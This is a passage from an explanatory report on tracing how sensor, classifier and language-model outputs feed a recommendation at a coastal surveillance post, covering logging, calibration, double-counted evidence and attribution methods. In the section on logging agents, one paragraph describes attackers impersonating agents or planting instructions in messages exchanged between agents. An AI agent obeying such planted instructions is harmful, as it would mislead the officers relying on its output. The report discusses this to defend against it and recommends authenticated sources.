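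SAPIENT, a British standard for networks of sensors that process their own data, comes closest to covering the lower half of the coastal post. An earlier version, the *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, defines status and detection reports and lists standard object types and behaviours. The current version is BSI Flex 335, which, according to *SAPIENT Proto Files*, covers the interfaces between the sensors and other edge nodes, the fusion node and any application that handles the messages. The steps from a ranking module to a written summary would need something else.

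*Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) describes how a new sensor would join a SAPIENT network. The sensor registers once, declaring its type, location and coverage. It then sends periodic detections and tracks, plus regular status messages to show that it is working. The developers have tried this only with their own mock fusion node, and connecting it to a commercial command system is future work. Separating the facts a sensor sends once from those it sends continually is still useful, particularly on a slow link.

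The reasoning behind SAPIENT also explains how officers lose sight of individual sensors. *SAPIENT for Multi-Object Tracking and Decentralised Processing* (Thomas, 2022) describes an older arrangement that continuously sent raw data to analysts, who had too much of it and grew less vigilant over time. In the newer one, the "analyst is detached from individual sensing modalities". Thomas presents this as progress, and for a tired analyst watching many screens it surely is. But it also means that the analyst can't check what a particular sensor recorded unless someone deliberately builds in a way to do so.

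Other formats record little more than who sent a report and when. Cursor on Target is a widely used format for sharing the positions of moving objects, and *CoT Domain Model* sums up its contents as "what", "when" and "where". A "how" field adds a short code for how the coordinates were obtained, such as from a person's estimate or a GPS reading. The code helps someone judge the position, but not whether a boat is armed.

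The developer documentation for Lattice, command software from the US defence company Anduril, lists provenance fields for the integration that supplied an object's data, the type of data, the source's own identifier and the time of the last update. A similar NATO schema for tracking friendly forces has fields for the source's nation, the releasing system, the originator and the time. With fields like these, the officer would know whom to call about the data, but not that the second-ranked identification was a fishing boat.

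The US intelligence community's sourcing directive, ICD 206, applies to written analysis rather than sensor data. Its 2015 version requires analysts to cite their sources and describe what affects the quality of each one, such as its age or the chance of deception. It also encourages them to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and explain which ones matter most to the main judgments. The language model's three sentences are a short piece of intelligence writing, so they could follow the same rules: "Possibly an armed craft. This rests mainly on one camera label in poor light. The radio match is weak and its library entry is of unknown age." This version is barely longer than the original, and it tells the officer which evidence to check.

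### Logging a language-model agent

A language-model agent needs a longer log than a classifier because it can choose what to read and which tools to run. The log should contain:

- the whole prompt, including standing instructions that the user never sees
- the model, its version and its settings
- each document the agent retrieved, with the passage it received and the document's date
- each tool call, meaning what the agent asked another program to do and what came back, including errors
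- each message between agents, with the sender's verified identity
- the output, and any change a person made to it

At the coastal post, a reviewer could use such a log to trace where "confirmed" came from. Suppose the standing instructions tell the model to mention how many sensors support the finding. The fusion engine gave the model a sensor count of three, and the model turned "three sensors" into "confirmed by three sensors". The count was right and the instruction was reasonable, so a reviewer can find the error only by reading the prompt, input and output together. The log has to keep the original output because a language model can produce different text from the same prompt, so running it again may not reproduce the error. Asking the model why it wrote "confirmed" would not replace the log, since the answer would be newly generated text and could also be wrong.

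Messages between agents need authentication as well as a sender's name in the text. Without it, a log would record an intruder's message under the name of the radar agent. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attackers impersonated agents or planted instructions in the material that agents exchange, with success rates of up to 100 per cent against systems without adequate safeguards. They recommend that every instruction be attributable to an authenticated source in the chain of command, with full logging for later audit.

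PROV-AGENT, which Renan Souza and colleagues published in 2025, extends the W3C model to agents. It treats prompts and responses as entities and model calls as activities, so one graph can connect an agent's answer to the data that other programs produced earlier. The researchers built it for scientific computing and tested an open-source version across edge devices, cloud services and supercomputers. That suggests keeping these records is practical on good, unjammed networks, but the tests don't establish whether it would work on a ship or at a remote post.

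No officer will read an agent's full log in ten minutes, so a more practical design attaches record identifiers to each sentence of the summary. The phrase "armed fast craft" would carry only the identifier of the camera's record. A program can then check that every identifier leads to a real record and that each number matches its source. A person still has to judge whether "confirmed" fairly describes what those records contain.

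### The Pentagon's software instruction

The Pentagon now requires many records about software, though most concern how teams make it. A paragraph on transparency in DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) requires records of AI models, versions and datasets, but only those "used to generate or test software". Read literally, that covers an AI tool that helped write the fusion engine's code, but not the label "armed fast craft" or its score. One of the paragraph's stated purposes is "traceability of AI-driven components", which gives some support to a broader reading. However, the paragraph doesn't mention outputs.

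The instruction also uses "provenance" in an unexpected sense, to mean a verifiable history of the software's origin and build process rather than the history of a piece of information. An officer would benefit from this only indirectly. "Boat classifier 3.2" in a component record is useful only if someone can establish exactly which software carries that number and that nobody has tampered with it. The instruction requires machine-readable evidence of both.

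The clause on performance is perhaps the most useful for reviewers. It requires the responsible organisation to define measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. An organisation probably cannot monitor the camera classifier's accuracy without keeping its labels and finding out later which boats were armed. If it does this properly, it will already have much of the component record.

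The instruction covers commercial products and cloud services as well as software that the department develops itself. It excludes software funded as research or prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A detector on trial with a unit could therefore produce labels for some time before these rules apply to it.

Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a responsible-AI checklist for defence projects, also focuses on development. Its questions cover whether teams plan to document where their data came from, who labelled it and what changes they made to it, and whether they will track model versions against test results. These are good questions to put to a supplier, but an engineer could answer all of them without recording anything about tonight's boat.

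### When the radio link is too narrow

Suppose the camera mast stands on an islet and its only connection to the post is a radio link that carries 64 kilobits per second. The classifier runs at the mast, and its video needs 4 megabits per second. The figures are invented but realistic in scale.

| What the mast sends | Size | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Basic detection message: label, score, time, position | 250 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
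| Full component record | 1,250 bytes | 0.16 seconds |
| Image crop showing only the boat | 30 kilobytes | about 4 seconds |
| One whole frame | 400 kilobytes | 50 seconds |
| Ten minutes of video | 300 megabytes | about 10 hours 25 minutes |

Sending one basic message a second takes 2 kilobits per second. Live video takes 2,000 times as much capacity and would need more than sixty such links, so it cannot be sent here. But the full record is only a kilobyte larger than the basic message, so the narrow link is a poor reason to leave out the runner-up label.

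Sending a full record for each of six boats every second would take 60 of the 64 kilobits. With the SAPIENT approach, the mast can reduce this by sending the sensor and model version once at registration and afterwards only what has changed. It could also send a full record only when a label or score changes noticeably.

The image crop is the obvious substitute for video. Within four seconds the officer can see the upright shape, which is the most useful information the mast can provide. However, a still image won't show whether the crew are hauling nets, and a tight crop may cut off the net. Heavy compression can blur the detail that distinguishes a winch from a gun mount.

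If the system sends only the highest-scoring frame, the reviewer sees the picture that most favours the label. It would be fairer to also send the frame in which "armed fast craft" scored lowest. Sending both would take eight seconds, which is acceptable with ten minutes to go. Another option is a five-second clip at very low quality (200 kilobits per second), which would take about 16 seconds to arrive and would show movement but little detail.

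The mast can also send less radar and radio data. If the officer's doubt concerns a forty-second gap behind a ferry, the mast could send only the faint echoes from that minute, as dots on a map, in a small file. They would not help the officer check anything the tracker did earlier, and the officer would have to know that the gap existed before asking for them.

### When the reviewer is not allowed to see it

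Security rules can block source data even when the network has the capacity to carry it. In its architecture document for surveillance systems, NATO (2018) acknowledges that security and data-sharing policies "can still hinder the dissemination and retrieval" of data across a theatre. It leaves the problem to senior national officials, which is realistic but gives no immediate help to anyone on watch.

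Suppose an ally supplied the coastal post's library of known radars, and the officer has no clearance to see its entries. The officer can be shown the match with a patrol-craft radar, but not the age of the entry or the recorded pulses.

Labeling each field separately solves part of this, because a system could then release the score and the runner-up while withholding the pulses. If the whole record carries one label, only people cleared for its most sensitive field may read any of it. NATO lists one standard for writing confidentiality labels and another for binding metadata to data.

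The data's owner can also release a rougher version, for example "library entry more than five years old" without the date. Intelligence analysts do something similar when they describe the quality of a source without identifying it. The officer learns that the match is weak but can't tell whether the commercial radar in second place is common in this harbour, a question local knowledge might have answered.

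Another substitute is a cleared second reviewer, perhaps at a regional headquarters, who examines the pulses and the library entry and reports back. This reviewer is trained and, for a radar signal, may be better qualified than the officer to judge the source data. But the officer receives only a verdict, such as "the match is sound", and has no way to question it. The specialist, meanwhile, may not know that the camera's label depends on a shape seen in poor light. Each of them sees one weak piece of evidence and may assume that the other has the strong one.

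The second reviewer should therefore receive the unclassified records for the whole case and answer a specific question, such as "How much better is the patrol-craft match than the commercial one?" The reply needs its own record, with the reviewer's name, the time and what they examined, because otherwise it adds another source to the chain that nobody can inspect. A post that relies on this arrangement must also have someone with the right clearance on duty at dusk.

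### When the supplier keeps it secret

Suppliers understandably want to protect their models, training data and methods, but most of the component record reveals none of these. A buyer can insist on a runner-up label, a score and a version number without asking how the model works. Arguments over trade secrets should be limited to the processing history, and perhaps the reasons for a score, rather than covering all nine fields.

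Wei and Shu treat supplier secrecy as part of a larger problem they call decision sovereignty. They mean a state's ability to keep control of which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models, which versions run, what constraints apply, what the logs contain, and who gives final approval. They argue that a human in the loop does not guarantee this control if an outside supplier determines the options that reach that human. Their motivating case is the 2026 public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on military uses of Anthropic's model.

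Two of the risks they identify affect reviewers directly. "Version drift" occurs when a supplier updates a model and its pattern of errors changes. The officer may have learned over months how far to trust the radio classifier, and an unannounced update makes that experience unreliable. "Audit asymmetry" means the user sees a model's behaviour only through the supplier's documents and interfaces, and so may be unable to reconstruct why the system suppressed, altered or refused an output.

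They propose a layer of state-owned software around the commercial models. It would log the model, version and prompts, the rules that applied and what people did. It would also convert every model's output into a common form so that the state can replace one supplier with another. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and the paper promotes the authors' own design while withholding its internal mechanisms as trade secrets. That secrecy is awkward in a paper about auditability, though the idea of logging on the buyer's side of the boundary doesn't depend on their design.

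Such a layer records only what crosses the boundary. If a supplier's hidden filter deletes a sentence from the summary before the summary leaves the model, the log contains the shortened summary and no sign of the deletion. The common form can also lose information that the supplier has sent, such as "fishing boat", if it has room for only one label and one score. The form should have at least the nine fields of the record.

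Contracts can give the buyer more access. The Pentagon's software instruction says that agreements for cloud software "should include" government data rights, export in non-proprietary formats, incident reporting and continuous monitoring. For software in general, the default is to make source code, algorithms and "logic processing" reusable across the department, with unlimited rights where possible. But the instruction also tells organisations to use commercial products before developing their own. Suppliers of commercial products usually offer narrower rights, so the department could favour the software it is least able to inspect.

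Licence terms must also address "audit rights". In software licensing, the term often means the supplier's right to check how many copies a customer uses, so a programme office that wants the right to audit a component's outputs should include that right explicitly. A useful clause would require the supplier to deliver all nine fields with every result, give notice before any version change, and let the government keep running the old version until it has tested the new one.

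Contractual access typically lets engineers or auditors examine a supplier's files on request, which is too slow for an officer who has ten minutes for a review. A contract clause helps that officer only if it requires the component itself to send the information.

If a supplier will not disclose how a model works, the buyer can still test it from outside. Testers could paint the upright shape out of pictures and see whether the camera classifier still reports "armed fast craft". If it usually does not, they can warn officers that the classifier depends heavily on shapes on the foredeck. That warning is about the classifier in general, so the officer would still need the crop to find out whether this boat has a winch.

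## How layers lose, distort and double-count component inputs

Accurate component inputs can still produce a misleading recommendation. A fusion engine may treat an uncertain label as certain, count the same evidence twice or build on an earlier mistake. It may also not receive a report that would have changed its estimate. All of this can happen at the coastal post while every component works as designed, and the officer's three-sentence summary would look the same as if none of it had.

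### A label without its doubt

On a hazy evening, another boat approaches the post. The camera classifier gives "warship" 55 per cent and "fishing boat" 45 per cent. The message format has room for only one label, so the classifier passes on "warship".

Suppose that one in ten unidentified boats on this approach is a warship and the rest are fishing boats. The fusion engine's multiplication of odds is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

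odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Turning the classifier's 55 and 45 per cent into a likelihood ratio takes an assumption about its starting point. Assume equal class priors, meaning that its scores treat the two kinds of boat as equally likely before it processes the picture. The ratio is then 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2:

1/9 × 1.2 ≈ 0.14, a probability of 12 per cent

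The picture has barely changed the estimate. But the fusion engine can't do this sum, because it has only the word "warship". It relies instead on the classifier's test results. In tests, the classifier labelled 90 per cent of warships and 10 per cent of fishing boats "warship", so a typical "warship" label has a ratio of 9:

1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50 per cent

The engine's figure of 50 per cent is correct on average, since half of the boats that receive this label are warships, but it is far too high for this boat. The engine would give the same figure to a boat that the classifier scored at 99 per cent. That would be too low, since the boat's ratio would be 99 and its probability of being a warship 92 per cent.

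The probability depends heavily on the assumed class priors. If the scores had reflected a training set with four fishing boats for every warship, a score of 55 per cent would have meant a likelihood ratio of 4.9 and a probability of 35 per cent. If the training set had matched the traffic on this approach, the probability would have been 55 per cent. An officer who sees the score therefore needs to know what mix of boats it reflects.

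The fusion engine discarded some of the uncertainty about the twelve-metre boat from the first example in the same way. It gave the camera label a ratio of 10, as it does for every score above 0.7. If the label's score of 0.81 were a reliable probability based on equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats, the ratio would have been 0.81/0.19, or 4.3, and the final estimate would have been 0.81 instead of 0.91.

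### Calibration

These sums work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. To check this, testers group boats by score, find out what each boat was, and compare each group's average score with its share of correct labels. If 100 boats scored about 0.81 for "warship" and 60 of them were warships, engineers could correct the scores with a table that converts 0.81 to 0.60. The 0.60 would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and testers at a quiet harbour might need years to record 100 boats in one score band.

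Calibration also depends on where and when the system is used. The 0.55 score from the hazy evening may be perfectly calibrated for an even mix of boats, yet only 12 per cent of the boats with that score on this approach would be warships. Changes in the images can do more damage. In his report for the ICRC, Holland Michel warns that subtle differences in how data are collected can cause errors. He cites a 2021 Defense One article about an Air Force targeting AI that appeared to have a success rate of 90 per cent when the real rate was closer to 25. If "warship" labels were right only a quarter of the time in a test with equal numbers of both boats, the label would be evidence against a warship. Its likelihood ratio would be 1/3, and the estimate would fall from 10 per cent to about 4.

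Holland Michel calls a confidence score an imperfect measure of whether a prediction is true in a particular case. Calibration makes the score more useful, but a calibrated score reflects how often predictions are correct across a group of boats. An officer who sees a net winch in the picture has information about that boat that the group average doesn't include.

### One camera, counted twice

The post now adds a second module that reads the same camera feed and judges boats by the outline of the hull. Both modules report "warship", and each has a ratio of 9 in its own tests. The fusion engine multiplies them as if they were independent:

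1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, a probability of 90 per cent

If the second module only repeats what the first one found, its report adds no evidence, so its ratio should be 1. Counting the evidence once gives 50 per cent.

The second ratio should always be calculated only from boats that the first module has already labelled "warship". It compares how often the second module reports "warship" for the real warships in that group with how often it does so for the fishing boats. Suppose these rates are 96 per cent for warships and 60 per cent for fishing boats, because haze that misleads one module often misleads the other. The ratio is then 1.6, and the probability that the boat is a warship is 62 per cent. Testers can measure this ratio only by running both modules on the same pictures. Separate tests would give a ratio of 9 for each module and would not show that the two often make the same mistakes.

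Calibrating each module doesn't solve the problem, since two well-calibrated modules can still produce a badly calibrated total.

Shared data is only one cause. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also lists shared noise, a shared map or prior, and cases where one stream already includes measurements from another. Loops between headquarters may be the hardest to notice. Suppose the post sends its "hostile, 0.91" assessment to a regional headquarters, which adds the boat to a shared map and sends the map back to the post as a headquarters report. If the fusion engine treats this report as a new source with a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds rise from 10 to 50 and the probability from 91 to 98 per cent, without any new observation of the boat.

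If reports carry the identifiers of their source data, software can catch exact repeats like this one, but not errors shared by two different cameras looking through the same haze. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails when several robots or sensors pool their estimates.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers who know how strongly two errors are correlated can include this in the calculation, but they often don't know. For numerical estimates such as position and speed, the standard safeguard is covariance intersection. It combines two estimates, *a* and *b*, whose covariance matrices *A* and *B* describe the size of their errors in each direction and how those errors are related:

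P⁻¹ = wA⁻¹ + (1 − w)B⁻¹

x = P[wA⁻¹a + (1 − w)B⁻¹b]

Here *x* is the combined estimate, *P* is its claimed covariance and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make *P* small. The inverse of a covariance matrix measures precision. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds the two precisions, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, so it never counts shared precision twice.

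The one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose the radar puts the boat 7,400 metres from the harbour mouth and a camera-based rangefinder puts it at 7,460 metres, each with a standard error of 100 metres. The variance of each is 100², or 10,000. Both methods average the two distances and get 7,430 metres, but they claim different errors. Ordinary fusion claims a variance of 5,000, or an error of 71 metres. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives:

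1/P = 0.5/10,000 + 0.5/10,000 = 1/10,000

The claimed error therefore stays at 100 metres. The true variance of the average is 10,000 × (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors:

| Correlation between errors | True error | Claimed by ordinary fusion | Claimed by covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 m | 71 m | 100 m |
| 0.5 | 87 m | 71 m | 100 m |
| 1 | 100 m | 71 m | 100 m |

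Covariance intersection never understates the error here, but in one dimension it never improves on the better of the two estimates. It is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. For example, the radar might be accurate to 20 metres in distance and 200 metres sideways, and the camera the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection then gives an estimated error of 28 metres in both directions, compared with 20 metres for ordinary fusion.

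According to *State Estimation* (2026), the method is safe for any weight between 0 and 1 but gives pessimistic results because it treats all the data as totally correlated. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives a numerical example in which the method's error bound is very conservative, and proposes an alternative designed around a worst-case correlation. The designers of the coastal post know that both modules use the same camera but not how much their errors overlap. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as mature, and fusion with partial knowledge, as at the coastal post, as an active area of research.

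The safety guarantee also depends on the original estimates. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), the combined estimate is conservative if each original one is. If the tracker picked up the wrong boat behind the ferry and still reports an error of 100 metres, covariance intersection will not correct the mistake.

Engineers can look for such problems by comparing the system's estimated errors with its actual ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends continuously monitoring statistics that make this comparison. The simplest version divides each squared error by the system's estimated variance, and the result should average about 1. If the radar and the rangefinder always had the same error and the engine treated them as independent, the average would be 2.

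Covariance intersection does not apply directly to labels, but a similar method for odds raises each likelihood ratio to a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For the two camera modules, this gives a combined likelihood ratio of 9^0.5 × 9^0.5 = 9 and a probability of 50 per cent. If the reports had been independent, the correct probability would have been 90 per cent, and the method would have given the officer a much weaker warning about a real warship than it should have. The method therefore suits modules that share a camera, but not every pair of sensors at the post.

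### Five steps, each right 95 per cent of the time

Before the officer reads that a boat is hostile, the system has to crop the boat from the frame, label it, match the label to the correct radar track, rank the boat and write the summary. Suppose each step is right 95 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result:

0.95⁵ = 0.77

Nearly a quarter of the results are wrong, although every supplier can honestly advertise 95 per cent.

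The figure of 77 per cent is too low if the errors tend to affect the same boats. The share of correct results is 95 per cent if all five steps fail on the same hazy pictures, and 75 per cent if no two errors affect the same boat, so assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case. The figure is also too low if later steps correct earlier ones, as when the radar and radio evidence outweighs a wrong camera label. Some errors, such as swapping the fifth and sixth boats in the ranking, don't matter.

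This estimate is too optimistic if the steps perform worse in service than in testing. Suppose each step is right 85 per cent of the time for the tenth of boats that arrive at dusk, and 96 per cent of the time for the rest. Each step's average is still about 95 per cent, but only 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent, of the results at dusk are right, and this is the figure an officer on the evening watch needs.

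Even if the 77 per cent figure is accurate, the probability that a warning is correct can be much lower. Suppose 10 of 100 boats are hostile and the system is right about 77 per cent of both hostile and harmless boats. It would correctly flag about 8 hostile boats and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones, so only about 27 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

Holland Michel calls an error that passes through all later steps a "cascading error". In one of his examples, a mapping system puts a civilian building in the wrong place, which distorts all later planning for that area. In another, one system identifies a threat, a second plans a response and a third chooses the weapon. When the links between systems are automatic, fewer people can stop a mistake, and those who remain probably can't evaluate every part of the result. These examples illustrate how errors spread, but they include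 no measurements of how often it happens.

### What lower layers discard

Suppose a radar tracker discards 2,000 faint echoes one night, including those from six small boats, and passes on the tracks of 54 other boats. An officer reviewing the tracks can reject false alarms, but the six discarded boats never appear on the screen, so even a perfect review of all 54 tracks will miss one boat in ten.

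Filtering can also make the remaining evidence one-sided. Suppose the camera module sends an alert only when a frame's highest-scoring label is "warship". Across 20 frames of one boat, it scores "fishing boat" highest in 13 and "warship" highest in 7. The fusion engine receives the 7 alerts but none of the 13 results that contradict them.

A missing report can be evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of warships on this approach keep their navigation radar switched off, compared with 20 per cent of fishing boats. The absence of a radar signal then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a warship, and should raise a 50 per cent estimate that the vessel is a warship to 75 per cent. An engine that processes only the reports it receives would leave the estimate at 50 per cent, and the officer would underestimate the threat.

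Filtering makes sense when bandwidth is limited and analysts are overloaded. But someone has to define in advance what is relevant, and Holland Michel notes that a tool that summarises intelligence may leave out information that becomes important later. Counting what each filter removed, and keeping a small sample for checking, would at least show the scale of the problem without overwhelming the officer.

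Some of the worst cases involve information that never entered the system. Holland Michel writes that the target recognition systems involved in the shootdowns of civilian airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020 did not take in air traffic control data. The operators probably knew this, he writes, but it apparently did not make them less certain that the aircraft were hostile. An on-screen note that a source is missing may therefore not be enough.

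### Several judgments in one output

Holland Michel argues that these problems become harder to manage as one system takes over more tasks. A single tool might detect a target, estimate its role in a larger enemy network, simulate several attacks and choose one. People used to make some of these judgments separately. An officer who can only approve or reject the combined result cannot accept the radar data while doubting the camera data.

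This describes the most integrated systems. One expert he consulted pointed out that military personnel still have specific roles, many of which involve only one kind of decision support. A chain with several review points would avoid some of the problem if the reviewers can see and change what passes through.

Each additional task also brings assumptions. According to Holland Michel, sensor data has no meaning without an assumption, made by a person or built into a model, about what a measurement indicates. In his example, a system is more likely to mark a vehicle as hostile if the vehicle is driving unusually, comes from a particular area and appears soon after enemy action nearby. Each assumption may be reasonable, but a user who sees only "hostile" cannot tell which ones the result depends on.

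The twelve-metre boat's score of 0.91 rests on similar assumptions. The fusion engine gives a fast, direct course a ratio of 4. If fishing crews also hurry home at dusk, that ratio should be 1, and the score falls to 0.71. If, in addition, the patrol-craft radar is common on local boats and its ratio should be 2 instead of 5, the score falls to 0.50.

Real systems have relied on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Holland Michel cites SKYNET, an American data analysis system that used location and phone records to identify likely members of Al Qaeda. It rated a well-known journalist as more likely to be a member than many actual members, presumably because reporters on the group travel to the same places and talk to the same people. He also describes a 2015 airstrike on a car-bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, which killed 70 civilians. The model used to estimate civilian harm did not account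 for secondary explosions. A military official later said that no one who knew what the factory made should have relied on the estimate.

Uncertainties can also interact. Holland Michel points out that no single measure covers every kind of uncertainty, and that the total becomes harder to convey when several of them combine. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the tracker joined two different boats when the ferry passed. If it did, the course and the radio match may belong to the other boat, leaving only the camera's label and an estimate of 33 per cent. Averaging the two possibilities gives:

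0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.79

A second boat might also score 0.79 because all its evidence is moderately strong. The officer could learn a lot about the first boat by checking whether another boat came out from behind the ferry, but that wouldn't help with the second.

A single calibrated probability is all the officer needs if the only choices are to intercept or wait. With ten minutes left, the officer can also look for more evidence, but cannot tell from the number 0.79 where to look.

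### When fusion helps

Combining sensors usually makes the answer more accurate, which is the best argument for layered architectures. Holland Michel accepts that fusion can help, as when a radar picks up an unfamiliar shape on a road and a camera helps to identify it as a truck, a person or a tank. But he warns that combining sources can also increase the total uncertainty, because each brings its own inaccuracies.

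Combining sensors can make a system more or less accurate than a single sensor. Suppose three sensors are each right about 90 per cent of boats and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the system will be right 97 per cent of the time. If all three always fail on the same boats, it will be right 90 per cent of the time, no better than one sensor. If the errors are independent but two of the sensors are right only 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote will be right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than the good sensor alone.

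Fusion therefore helps most when the sensors tend to fail in different conditions, the engine weights each one to suit the current conditions, and all the reports concern the same object. If its likelihood ratios are correct and account for any overlap between the reports, an engine should on average do at least as well as its best sensor, because it gives little weight to weak evidence. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a sensible use of different sensors to protect a military camp. A wide-area sensor detects movement and gives it a coarse label, such as a fast vehicle or a group of people, and separate cameras then provide live close-ups for the officer. The paper presents this design as a schematic and does not measure whether it improves accuracy.

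The same distinction affects how much an officer should read into agreement. If three sensors are each right 90 per cent of the time and hostile and harmless boats are equally common, a unanimous report is wrong about once in 730 cases when the sensors' errors are independent, and once in ten when their errors always coincide. A summary that reads "three sensors agree" would not show the officer which case applies.

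## Working out how much each component mattered

An officer who doubts the camera's label will want to know how much it changed the estimate, and whether the recommendation would change without it. Both are questions of attribution, which is how much each component's input contributed to the combined output. They can be answered with one line of arithmetic for the coastal post's present fusion engine, but in a chain of language-model agents, the best published methods still miss the faulty step about half the time.

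### Weights of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the fusion engine's multiplication of odds into addition, and statisticians call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio its weight of evidence. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of 1 means that the report doubled the odds. For the twelve-metre boat:

| Item | Odds or ratio | Weight, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/20 | −4.3 |
| Camera label | 10 | +3.3 |
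| Fast, direct course | 4 | +2.0 |
| Radio match | 5 | +2.3 |
| Final odds | 10 | +3.3 |

The camera label supplied 3.3 of the 7.6 doublings in favour of "hostile", or 43 per cent. Evidence that the boat was harmless would have a negative weight.

These weights are exact and don't depend on the order in which the reports arrive. Changes in probability do depend on it. The camera raises the estimate from about 5 per cent to 33 per cent if it reports first, but from 50 per cent to 91 per cent if it reports last.

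The split is exact only as an account of how the engine used its ratios. If the ratio for the course is wrong, so is its weight of +2.0. When reports overlap, the split also depends on the order in which the engineers enter them. On the hazy evening, two modules read the same camera. Whichever one the engineers enter first gets 3.2 doublings (a ratio of 9), and the other gets 0.7 (a ratio of 1.6).

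### Removing or changing one input

A trained neural network has no ratios to list, and a supplier may keep an engine's ratios secret. Engineers can still rerun the system without one input and compare the results. For this boat, the estimate of 0.91 falls to 0.50 without the camera label, 0.67 without the radio match and 0.71 without the course. If the post intercepts at 0.70 or above, removing the camera label or the radio match would change the recommendation, but removing the course would not. Knowing which inputs would change the recommendation is probably more useful to the officer than a percentage share for each one.

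Somebody has to decide what "without" means. The post's engine can skip a factor, but a neural network usually expects a value in every slot. Engineers have to fill the slot with a blank, an average or a different label, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a "fishing boat" label has a ratio of 1/5. Putting it in place of "armed fast craft" gives:

1/20 × 1/5 × 4 × 5 = 1/5, a probability of 17 per cent

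Removing the label shows what the engine would have estimated with the camera switched off. Replacing it shows what would have happened if the camera's second most likely label had been used. This is closer to what an officer wants to know when an apparent gun mount might be a net winch. The submarine example in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* uses replacement. In one simulation, the vessel is a fishing boat and a collision rule applies. In the other, it is a military vessel and the predicted outcome is an attack.

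The result also depends on where the re-run starts. Deleting the label inside the fusion engine tests only the later steps, while switching off the camera would also reveal any effect on the tracker. If the chain includes a language model, two runs on identical inputs can differ, so engineers need several runs with the input being tested and several without it.

### Shapley values

Removing one input at a time can't show how much each input mattered when one can stand in for another. Suppose the estimate is 10 per cent with no report, and 50 per cent with report A, report B or both, because B duplicates A. Removing either report alone leaves the estimate at 50 per cent, so each appears to contribute nothing, although together they raised it by 40 percentage points.

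Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, avoid this. The method adds the inputs one by one in every possible order, notes how much the estimate changes when each arrives, and averages the changes. For input *i* among *n* inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in *S*, and v(S) is the system's estimate from only those inputs. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

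Reports A and B can come in two orders. In either order, the first report adds 40 points and the second adds none. Each report therefore averages 20 points, and the two averages add up to the 40 points that need explaining.

Either report is enough by itself, and the pair is worth only as much as whatever both are based on. Discarding one report would not change the estimate, so a reviewer should not expect it to fall by 20 points. Nor should they conclude from the removal test that the reports are unimportant. If both come from one camera frame, the officer should check that frame and not take extra confidence from the reports' agreement, since that would count the same evidence twice.

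Shapley values can't establish this alone, because quite different situations produce the same numbers:

| How the reports relate | Neither | One only | Both | Lost by removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Each adds its own share | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Useful only together | 10% | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 20 points |

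Engineers who report Shapley values should therefore report the removal results too, including what happens when they remove suspected duplicates together.

For the twelve-metre boat, calculating Shapley values adds little to simple removal. The Shapley values are 40 points for the camera, 25 for the radio and 21 for the course, while simple removal gives 41, 24 and 19. The number of estimates needed also rises steeply with the number of inputs, because every combination of inputs needs its own. Three inputs have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million.

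Sampling only some of the orders reduces the work. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for the steps in a language-model agent's run, re-running the agent after changing chosen steps. In a synthetic test, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to two interacting steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. The test is a good check of the mathematics, but a real chain of agents is much less tidy than a synthetic model with a known answer.

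### Why explaining every layer does not explain the combination

A feature's effect on one layer can be much larger or smaller than its effect on the next. Suppose engineers blank out the upright shape on the foredeck, and the camera's score falls from 0.81 to 0.72. An explanation of the camera classifier could correctly list the shape as the part of the picture that raised the score most. But the fusion engine treats every score above 0.7 alike, so the estimate stays at 0.91. On another boat, the same test might lower the score from 0.71 to 0.69. If the engine ignores labels that score 0.7 or less, the estimate would fall to 0.50.

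For the same reason, a reviewer can't multiply the shares from different layers to find a component's share of the recommendation. If the shape accounts for 60 per cent of the camera's score and the camera for 43 per cent of the evidence, the shape doesn't necessarily account for 26 per cent of the recommendation.

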